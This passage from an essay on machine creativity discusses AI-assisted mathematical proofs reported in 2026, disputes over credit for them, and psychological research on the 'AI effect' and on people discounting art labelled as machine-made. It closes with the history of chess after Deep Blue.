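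Both beliefs were wrong. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the first algorithm reduces the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, even if it has no extra overheads. The result matters because it refutes two hypotheses on which researchers had based many claims about what computers can't do quickly.

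The new algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but computes only selected entries of the result. If the tables measure N by D and D by N, the full product has N² entries. For thin enough tables, the algorithm finds up to N²/√D chosen entries in about N²/D^0.063 operations, fewer than it would take to write out the whole product. It modifies Don Coppersmith's multiplication method, which rests on an identity of Arnold Schönhage's, to skip the operations that the chosen entries don't need. Other researchers had already proved reductions that extend the saving to 3SUM and shortest routes.

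An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams say they did not come up with it. They made it readable, supplied missing citations, removed its reliance on random choices and strengthened it. Vassilevska Williams has said that the model took exactly the approach that she and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried unsuccessfully a few years earlier with other identities. She thinks people in the field were extremely close, and that the model could succeed only because of their work.

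In Boden's terms this looks like exploration, because the model searched a region that specialists had already marked as promising and found the identity that worked. It affected the field more than the word "exploration" suggests, because it overturned an assumption that experts had relied on. Kekulé's discovery did the same, but he had to drop his assumption to reach the answer. The new algorithm breaks no rule of the subject, which shows that orthodox methods can also change what everybody in a field believes.

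### A new equation for an old conjecture

An OpenAI result from the same month has a better claim to have introduced something new. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods, so they are much less concentrated on average over time than at their peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case of this local smoothing conjecture in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a computer-checkable version followed the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture the year before.

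*王的猜想，被AI一夜通关*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays OpenAI's explanation that the model introduced a novel auxiliary equation, which is not part of the conjecture but helps to prove it. Critics who think models can only combine existing ideas would have to explain where the equation came from. However, this description comes from the company that built the model, and inventing helpful objects is a standard mathematical technique. The equation may be new in the way that a new chess opening is new, which would make the proof exploratory. If mathematicians come to use the equation to ask questions they could not ask before, the proof would be better described as transformational. It will probably take several years of work by other people to find out which description fits.

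### Old tools in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis implies that primes never stray very far from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community confirmed it the next day.

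*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest stage puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, throughout very distant stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would contradict that limit. The third uses a known symmetry, which pairs every zero on the left with one on the right, to rule out zeros on the left as well.

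The second and third stages are well understood. The first stage combines several existing tools from number theory, including theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Mathematicians had used theta lifts for decades, but this proof chains about √x of them when the sums run up to x. If x is a trillion, that means a million lifts in a row. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting such a long chain, and expected its length to astonish other mathematicians.

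He describes his part as combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering Claude to the corresponding real one. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Both therefore contributed ideas, although the only detailed account of who did what comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude.

It is hard to judge whether the proof contains new concepts because nobody has read all of it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages if written out for people. Alpöge originally gave a figure of more than 250,000 but later admitted that this was a joke. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

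The neuroscientist Tony Zador made a rough attempt to measure the proof's breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. The sorting was automatic and relied on file names, and a proof this long has more opportunity to draw on different fields. The result still agrees with what mathematicians had told Zador, that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones and that the Riemann proof, as far as they can yet tell, needed no new kind of mathematics.

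The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. People who quote this as a failed prediction tend to overlook the second possibility. Boden called making new connections between distant areas combinational creativity, and on present evidence that best describes the Riemann proof.

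The evidence is firmer for a close relative of the problem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the zeros stay away from one edge of the region where they could lie, but need not all be on the line. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, and number theorists have worked through it. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Radziwiłł still considers its implications "staggering", since most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

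Dunn's judgement deserves the most weight, because he knows the techniques and has studied the proof, but it does not show that every AI proof is of the same kind. Pagel thinks the Riemann code almost certainly contains connections nobody had made before, or even new techniques, but that no one knows where. Zador compares the way the machine found the proof to Deep Blue's brute-force search through chess moves. Pagel replies to this kind of comparison that brute force cannot solve such problems, and that the systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy, dividing it into smaller claims and abandoning dead ends. She is right that nobody could check every possible proof, because the number of proofs grows too quickly with length. A successful system, like AlphaGo, must have some way of picking out the lines worth following.

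Even specialists can struggle to tell a new idea from a badly explained old one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent many years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved in the same October release. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first impression that the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. She had spent only one evening reading it, which suggests that early verdicts on originality, whether favourable or unfavourable, may not last.

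### New to whom?

Boden's distinction between psychological and historical novelty now matters in bitter arguments about credit. It once seemed useful mainly for thinking about children who reinvent Shakespeare's images.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a fluid under an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery, given the human research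 behind this one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, obtained with heavy use of AI, that requires no outside force.

The two sides agree that the proof is correct, but checking it again would not show where the method came from, because the proof would look the same under either account. If OpenAI's account is right, the method was psychologically new to its system, even though two people already had it. If Buckmaster's is right, the method came from people and the system made it work. Even a rumour that reveals no method can help a company, because the company can learn from it which of many famous problems is ready to be solved and so worth assigning thousands of agents to.

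The mathematician András Juhász points out in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people have this difficulty too. Someone may hear an idea in conversation, forget the conversation and later "independently" rediscover the idea. Juhász compares this to a language model with the conversation in its training data, but says he is not claiming this happened with Navier–Stokes.

A similar dispute arose in biology. In September, Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery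 is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

Coincidence is more plausible here than with a mathematical method, because the enzymes were already in the databases and two careful searches of the same data may well find the same thing. But the value of this discovery is less certain than that of a proof, since in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

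In both disputes, a search for an earlier source would have to go beyond the training data, because an idea could also reach a model through a user's prompt or the people who direct the search. A company can check its own records for this, but outsiders generally can't, so claims of independent discovery depend heavily on trusting the company that makes them. This is less of a concern for the 3SUM proof. Vassilevska Williams had tried the approach first but had not made it work, so nobody had a finished answer to pass on.

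### Who chose the problem

These results refute the claim that models cannot produce anything historically new and valuable. Nobody had proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension or solved 3SUM in fewer than about n² steps, and specialists had wanted the answers for decades. The number of failed attempts also matters little, because a proof checker can reject 4,999 bad proofs without any taste, whereas the taste involved in picking one good poem from 5,000 may belong entirely to the person who picked it.

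A critic can still say that people supplied the question and the reasons to care about it. Riemann stated the hypothesis, generations of mathematicians built on it, and Alpöge had planned to attempt it since he was a student. An earlier paper on the zeros of the zeta function, from August 2026, lists Claude as its only author. According to a note in Claude (2026), the argument is the model's, but Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians take responsibility for communicating the result.

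Within such a project, models do make some choices of their own. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of one Claude agent that worked for three and a half hours on the same subject. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea. The agent found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and reached a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. This resembles how artists accept and reject ideas in Beardsley's account. The agent could recognize what was useful for the task, but it did not decide that the task was worth doing, and Anthropic chose which transcript to publish.

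Several mathematicians see the same limit on a larger scale. Idrissi, who uses language models extensively in research, reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. Juhász notes that colleagues now say theory-building was always the real point of mathematics, and warns that AI may soon become good at it too. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof fails its purpose if it gives people no understanding.

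Someone who holds the agency condition can accept all these theorems and still deny that any model was creative, since we can't tell from a valid proof whether its author intended anything. But those who based their denial on what machines could produce now need a different reason if they want to keep their conclusion.

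## The AI effect and the evidence that people discount machine work

Critics were changing their reasons in this way long before a machine proved a famous theorem. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the habit in a mock theorem: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". On his website, in *CV*, Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so when a machine or an animal does something clever, they conclude that the ability must be something other than intelligence. Others later named this the AI effect.

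### Two versions of Tesler's theorem

Most writers quote the theorem differently, following Douglas Hofstadter, who reported it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says those were not his words. Tesler was recalling a remark from decades earlier and may have misremembered it, but his wording fits his explanation better. Hofstadter still seems to have understood the point, since he introduced the theorem by observing that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of real thinking.

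The difference matters because "AI" is also the name of a research field, and researchers naturally work on what they can't yet do. Wikipedia's *AI effect* attributes a similar remark from 1970 to the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who described AI as a collective name for the problems that computers couldn't yet solve properly. His remark is about how researchers use a label, and it doesn't imply that anybody has changed their mind about intelligence.

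In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox". In the passage that Wikipedia quotes, successful programs soon merged into whatever field they were useful in and became "silent partners" there, which left AI researchers with "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked". This is odd because most fields keep their successes. Smallpox, for example, is still considered a medical subject even though there is a vaccine. A 2002 column in Prospect, which already used the name "the AI effect", gives everyday examples of AI at work: phones that dialled a number when their owner spoke a name, websites that translated text well enough to give the gist, and online shops that recommended books based on earlier purchases.

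Also in 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested a cause, saying that once people understand how a system does something, they dismiss it as just computation. His account depends on people understanding the machine, whereas in Tesler's version the machine's success is enough. People usually understand how a simple program succeeds, but they understand a language model's successes only in outline. Even that partial understanding may produce the same reaction.

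Taken literally, Tesler's rule makes an intelligent machine impossible by definition. If people list algebra, translation and conversation as intelligent activities, and cross each one off when a machine manages it, no machine will ever do anything still on the list. The rule also implies that a student's algebra would stop being intelligent on the day software could do it, although nothing had changed in the student's head. Likewise, if people defined creativity as whatever machines haven't done yet, a poet's work would stop being creative once a machine could do it.

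Few people would endorse the rule in those words, but they may behave as if they followed it. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a dinner with the entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin, who was impressed by the new language models but said they were clearly not intelligent. The conversation reminded the blogger of the old saying. But Jakulin may have held the same standard for twenty years, rather than raising it after the models succeeded. Showing the AI effect requires comparing people's standards before and after a machine succeeds, or comparing the standards of people who know about the success with those of similar people who don't.

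The AI effect, in which people change a standard in response to machines, differs from the label effect, in which they think less of a work on learning that a machine made it. Someone who stops treating chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory shows the AI effect. So does someone who hears the same news and decides that love and humour are what really make us human, though that person has made no claim about chess and has only given more weight to things that machines lack. A reader who thinks less of a poem on learning that ChatGPT wrote it shows the label effect. This need not involve any change of standard, because the reader may always have preferred poems by people, just as some shoppers have always preferred handmade shoes.

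### An article about AI and an article about trees

The best-known experiments on the AI effect test whether news about machines changes what people consider essential to being human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, published five studies in 2023 with 5,111 participants in total. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the idea came from conversations about AlphaGo, in which people seemed defensive and tended to turn to what the program still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups, and suspected that AI had become one of those other groups.

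Santoro and Monin began by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten attributes, which the researchers called shared, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. It was large for the other ten, which they called distinctive, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, having desires and feeling love.

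In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings, but Simmons doesn't say how much higher. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a real shift may have been small.

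Later experiments tested other explanations. The article might have encouraged people to think of a non-human thing in human terms, which an article about trees would not do. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes rose in importance every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI, even when they only told participants that AI was improving.

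Santoro and Monin had also expected the shared attributes to become less important, but people who had just read about clever machines still considered logic and language as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did. This counts against Tesler's theorem, which says that people downgrade an ability once a machine has it. Some of the shared attributes, such as sensing temperatures, were never plausible marks of humanity and perhaps had little importance to lose. That doesn't explain the result for logic and language, which philosophers have treated as distinctively human for centuries. The experiments support the claim that people give more weight to what machines lack, but not the claim that they give less weight to what machines can do.

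Relabelling could still happen more slowly. Participants spent only a few minutes reading one article, whereas people's views of mental arithmetic changed over decades of using calculators. Santoro and Monin's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) says that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. A repeat of the study now would need to check the list again, since more people might count a sense of humour as shared with AI.

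The experiments bear on creativity only indirectly, because it was not on the list. The list did include desires and beliefs, which many defenders of the agency condition say a machine lacks. News about AI could therefore make the condition more attractive to people who had never thought about it. The experiments don't test this, and such an effect would not show that the condition is wrong.

Contact with machines can also have the opposite effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents show social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to them and judge human employees to be less human. People's view of the employees moves towards their lower view of machines, which led to various forms of mistreatment in the experiments. When the agents had abilities that no human could have, the result reversed and people seemed more human by contrast. These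 experiments measured how human particular workers seemed, whereas Santoro and Monin asked about human nature in general, so both results could be right. After talking to a friendly customer-service program, someone might see love as more essential to being human and still be ruder to the next human assistant.

### New standards for human art

If people give more weight to whatever machines lack, the standards for human artists' work may change too. *Moving the Goal Posts* tested this in two ways, first by examining discussions in Reddit's art forums and critical reviews on Artnet, an art-market website, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, evaluators treated criteria that do not apply to AI as more important and valuable, compared with criteria that do. A criterion that does not apply to AI might be what in an artist's life led to the work, while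 one that does might be how well the colours go together.

The timing is suggestive, but comparing dates can't separate ChatGPT's influence from that of other changes at about the same time. ChatGPT wrote text, and the image generators that worried artists most had appeared earlier in 2022. The forums may also have gained members who joined to complain about AI.

The second test was a pre-registered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. When rating the human's work, those who had seen the AI's first gave more importance to criteria that apply less to AI. Because both groups rated human work, dislike of the AI's sculpture can't explain the difference by itself.

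Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the dispute about creativity, because it concerns the criteria people use to judge art. It also shows why the AI effect could harm human artists as well as machines. A sculptor with flawless technique could lose standing to one with a more moving life story, even if neither has ever used a computer. But the experiment measured a shift between two consecutive ratings, which could fade by the next day. The online discussions cover a longer period, and because the two tests agree, together they are better evidence than either alone.

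### The same picture under two labels

Researchers usually measure the label effect by showing everyone the same work and varying who they say made it. *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four such studies with just over 2,000 people, and the effect appeared in only two. In the table, ratings run from 1 to 5, and d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation.

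| What people rated | Participants | Average with human label | Average with AI label | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style | 131 | 3.65 | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Posters from a supermarket's advertising | 303 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| Ideas for new businesses | 802 | 3.43 | 3.45 | −0.01 |
| Five of the same paintings, with the time spent on them | 808 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 0.54 |

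If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen rating of a picture labelled human-made is higher than one of a picture labelled AI-made about 57 per cent of the time. A d of 0.54 raises this to about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. The label therefore affects ratings, but the picture itself can still matter a great deal.

The choice of Aboriginal art complicates these results, because its value depends heavily on who made it. The creativity score in the first study averaged in ratings of authenticity and quality. A machine's imitation of Aboriginal art is less authentic in the ordinary sense, so participants who rated it lower were not obviously making a mistake. The last study replaced authenticity and quality with novelty and appropriateness and found a larger effect. This avoids the problem with authenticity, though some participants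 may have doubted that it was appropriate for a machine to paint in this tradition.

From the four studies in the table alone, we can't tell whether the subject or the study design explains why people seem to discount machine art but not machine marketing. Each participant in the two painting studies saw some works with a human label and others with an AI label, while each participant in the poster and business studies saw only one kind of label. Seeing both labels invites a comparison and may also reveal what the researchers are testing.

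Two later sets of experiments help settle this. *Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used only machine-made pictures, so any difference had to come from the label or from chance. In the first experiment, 60 Chinese students rated 80 paintings, half of them labelled as the work of fictional human painters. Each painting kept the same label throughout. The paintings with human labels scored higher for creativity (d = 0.63), beauty (0.92), delicacy (0.81) and liking (0.73). A separate group who saw no labels had rated the two sets almost identically, at 6.02 and 6.08 out of 9 for creativity.

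These figures are not directly comparable with the smaller ones from Magni and colleagues, because each student's score was an average over 40 paintings. Averages vary less than single ratings, so the same shift amounts to more standard deviations. The calculation also appears to treat the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. A common formula for paired ratings gives about 0.44 for creativity.

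In their fifth experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 102 students rate 60 possible uses for ten new materials, such as preserving flowers in a clear, watertight resin. The students who saw labels rated the ideas labelled as human and those labelled as machine-made much the same. Showing the same people both labels might have exaggerated the effect for paintings, but it didn't produce one here. The evidence that the labels made no difference is stronger for usefulness than for novelty. The usefulness ratings were about five times as probable if the label made no difference as if it did, but the novelty ratings were less than twice as probable.

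The other set is much larger. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants and published them in a journal of the American Psychological Association. Dolan (2026) describes them in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Participants who were told that a machine had written a text consistently rated it lower than those who were told that a person had. So the label effect also appears when people see only one label.

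Together, these results suggest that what people are judging matters more than how the study was designed. People mark down paintings, poems and stories because they are labelled as machine-made, but seldom do this with practical ideas. That fits the view that people want art to come from a person, but judge a practical product, such as a flower preservative, by whether it works.

Dolan reports how consistent the penalty for writing was, but not how large it was. Experiments in the series averaged about 1,700 participants, usually enough to detect a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations. A penalty can therefore be very consistent and still lower any one story's rating only slightly.

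### Effort, threat and authenticity

Magni and colleagues thought perceived effort might explain the discount. People often value an object more when they think its maker worked hard on it. In the poster study, participants rated the human designer's effort at 5.32 and the AI's at 4.11, although the posters were the same.

The results for creativity fit this explanation less well. Each extra point of perceived effort went with a creativity rating 0.25 points higher. The gap in effort was 1.21 points, so it should have lowered the AI's creativity rating by about 0.3. But the AI's posters scored only 0.03 lower, so something else must have raised their ratings by nearly as much. Magni and colleagues don't identify it. The ratings may also have influenced perceived effort, since participants judged effort after rating the posters and may have assumed that someone worked hard on a poster they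 liked.

The second painting study avoids this problem because the researchers controlled effort by varying how long each painting had supposedly taken. More time raised the average creativity rating from 4.01 to 4.11. Changing the stated maker from AI to human raised it from 3.84 to 4.27, about four times as much. Participants rated a human's quick painting higher than an AI's slow one. The stated time changed perceived effort by only 0.66 points, about half the gap between humans and AI in the poster study. But even if we double the effect of time on creativity ratings to allow for this, effort accounts for less than half of the difference between the labels. Magni and colleagues call effort a partial explanation, which seems right.

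Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the machine's reputation for hard work. They invented a program called SuperPainter, which had supposedly taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. Participants ranked it between ordinary AI and human artists for effort, and their average ratings for creativity, beauty and delicacy followed the same order. They didn't like its pictures significantly more than those of ordinary AI, however. The story also presented SuperPainter as an enhanced model, so people may have expected better pictures from it regardless of effort. (It is hard to think of many other products that would benefit from a claim to be slow.)

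Effort may also help explain why volunteers gave robot-drawn still lifes more credit after watching the robots draw. An arm moving a pen across paper looks like effort, even if it is only copying, while a finished picture on a screen shows no sign of the work behind it.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues tested whether people discount AI's work because they feel threatened by AI. They asked 120 students to choose the more creative painting from pairs in which one was attributed to a company's employees and the other to an AI model. Half the students read that the company wanted the model to help its artists and reduce their workload, and the other half read that the company might use it to replace them. Students who read about replacement chose the painting attributed to AI less often (d = 1.04). Both groups chose the painting attributed to employees more often than the one attributed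 to AI.

This is the largest effect on creativity in the set, but it is doubtful evidence about how people see pictures. The second group had read that the company would consider cutting jobs if the model performed well. A student who thought the AI's painting was better could still have chosen the other one to protect the artists. The choice would then be an expression of sympathy, or a kind of vote, and weak evidence of the student's opinion of the painting.

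In the first experiment, students with a more favourable view of AI in general also showed less bias on all four ratings. A fourth experiment tried to vary how much attention people paid to emotion in the paintings, but the instructions made no measurable difference. In an unplanned analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that people paid more attention to emotion when the label named a human, and rated those paintings higher. Since the planned part of the experiment failed, this result is a reason to run another experiment but doesn't establish that attention to emotion caused the higher ratings.

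Raj, Berg and Seamans looked for anything that would remove the penalty. They tried poems and prose, different emotional tones, and characters who were humans, animals, aliens or robots. One experiment, described in their *Online Appendix*, gave ChatGPT poems in either the first or third person to 1,440 Americans, a sample that matched the US population by age, race and gender. If readers objected to a machine writing "I", the penalty might have been smaller for poems in the third person. But changing the content did not consistently reduce the penalty.

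Five more experiments tried to improve people's opinion of the machine by giving them articles about its impressive thinking or emotional abilities, or by telling them its name and gender. None of this reliably helped either. The researchers also asked some of 3,590 participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic, and both groups gave the machine lower ratings. People showed no such bias when they judged the usefulness of business ideas and new materials. The kind of thing people are judging may matter more than which of its qualities they are asked about, since the participants who assessed logic were still judging a story.

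Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty better than the other explanations the researchers measured, which included effort and emotional depth. Dolan summarises the finding by saying that people view machine-written text as less authentic than human work. This identifies what readers object to more precisely than "bias" does, but it may not explain much, because some readers who call a poem inauthentic may just mean that no person wrote it.

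In three experiments, participants who were told that a person had used AI as a tool to write a story judged it as harshly as if AI had written it alone. The stories included award-winning ones that people had actually written. If readers were simply applying the agency condition, a human author with intentions should have restored at least some of the credit, as happens when a photographer uses a camera. Readers may have assumed that the person typed one line and accepted whatever came back. If they didn't, they were reacting to the involvement of AI itself, and the lack of an intentional agent can't fully explain the penalty.

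The attitudes studied in all of this research may change. Raj and his colleagues collected data for about two years from early 2023, and the penalty persisted throughout. They recruited participants from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology. If familiarity reduces the penalty, as Zhang and colleagues' result on attitudes might suggest, the general public could judge machine work even more harshly.

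### Who denies it most strongly

Most of these experiments measure how people judge particular works, and people could mark down a machine's poem while still believing that machines can be creative. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked directly whether AI can be creative, in a 2025 survey of AI practitioners in universities and industry and members of the public. Among the public, 74 per cent held strongly that AI models cannot be creative, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners. Overall opinion in both groups was against the idea that AI can be creative or make art, but practitioners were much more divided about creativity.

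The sample was small and far from random. After filtering, it contained 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, so the 32 per cent represents about 24 people. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Most participants lived in Europe, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. A gap of 42 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in groups of this size, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to take part, so the 74 per cent is not an estimate for any country's population.

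Unfamiliarity with the technology probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, since more than half of the public respondents used chatbots. Loakman and Lin suggest that the two groups may mean different things by "creative". Practitioners may call a system creative if it produces unique ideas, even when those ideas draw on its training data, while other people may expect intention and meaning. Practitioners' careers also depend on AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it, just as an illustrator losing commissions has a reason not to.

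A single survey can't show whether either group has changed its standards, so it is not direct evidence of the AI effect. But it does count against a simple reading of Brooks's remark, that understanding a system is enough to make people dismiss it as just computation. On that reading, the people who build and study these models should be the most dismissive, yet they were less than half as likely as the public to strongly reject machine creativity.

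## When raising the standard is bias and when it is a correction

People who change their standards after a machine succeeds may be protecting a special place for humans, or they may have learned something about the task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected the first. Nobody knew how Garry Kasparov's brain played chess, so in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* Dennett asked why anyone would insist that it worked nothing like IBM's Deep Blue: "Wishful thinking? Fear?" He imagined the objector retreating from chess to art, because chess is trivial by comparison "now that the World Chess Champion is a computer".

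The computer scientist David Gelernter gave the other reading in *How Hard Is Chess*, just before the last game of the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. He wrote that you can't do arithmetic without using your mind, but nobody thinks a calculator has one, so "we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind."

The experiments on discounting don't show which of these readings is right, because they measured whether people's judgements changed, not whether they became more accurate. Chess is a better case because people wrote down what they expected and we know how the machine won.

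### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there would never be a chess program that could beat every human player, because a program that good would have general intelligence and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979, but the idea behind it was respectable. The psychologist Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess was known to involve planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a champion program would need all of these.

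Deep Blue needed very little of this. It searched some 200 million lines of play a second to produce extremely good moves, which was all it could do. According to Davis, it could not answer questions about what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match against Kasparov. In February 1996, it won the first game but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told The New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes a similar near-consensus among commentators after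 Deep Blue won the 1997 match, that chess couldn't require intelligence if a simple search and a huge database were enough to play it. The paper calls this an example of AI's ever-moving goalpost.

People had a good reason to raise the standard. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned the game, using a general ability they could have used to learn many other things. A program can become good at chess in other ways, because its engineers can build in their own knowledge or give it practically unlimited practice. Chollet thinks that people who complain about the AI effect, including Pamela McCorduck, confuse the engineers' intelligence with the program they produced.

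A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with a general ability to learn becomes a chess master, and that only one in a million would without it. Learning that someone is a master then multiplies the odds that they have this ability by 1,000. Now suppose that a well-funded team building a program only for chess has an even chance of success, whether or not the program has a general ability to learn. A victory then leaves the odds unchanged. These numbers are invented, but the difference explains why it was reasonable to give up chess as a sign of intelligence in machines while keeping it as one in people. By the same reasoning, winning was no evidence against Deep Blue's intelligence, and the evidence against it was everything else the program couldn't do.

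Some experts did not revise the standard. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within a decade, told The New York Times that Deep Blue did think, because it could recognise and discard useless moves. Kasparov described one of its pawn sacrifices as "a wonderful and extremely human move" in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*.

Others had never accepted chess as a test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) records that Alan Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Their objection came long before Deep Blue, so they cannot be accused of raising the standard in response to it. But machines have since learned to use language too, and Gonçalves asks who would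 have said beforehand that this required no intelligence.

### What the loss of chess cost

Someone who says that only a general mind could do a task, and then sees a narrow program do it, has weaker grounds for saying the same about the next task. In the early 1980s, according to UC Santa Cruz (1996), Hofstadter speculated that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to become world chess champion or to compose deep and original music. But in 1996 he told The New York Times that chess lacked the emotional depth of music and literature.

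Music was already a doubtful standard. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter describes playing a mazurka in the style of Chopin at his piano in the spring of 1995. It was composed by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. The piece seemed to express something, and he was "truly shaken". EMI was openly a recombiner. It found recurring structures in a composer's pieces, cut the pieces up and reassembled the fragments so that each fitted its neighbours and came at a suitable place in the whole. When Hofstadter played a real Chopin mazurka and one of EMI's at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

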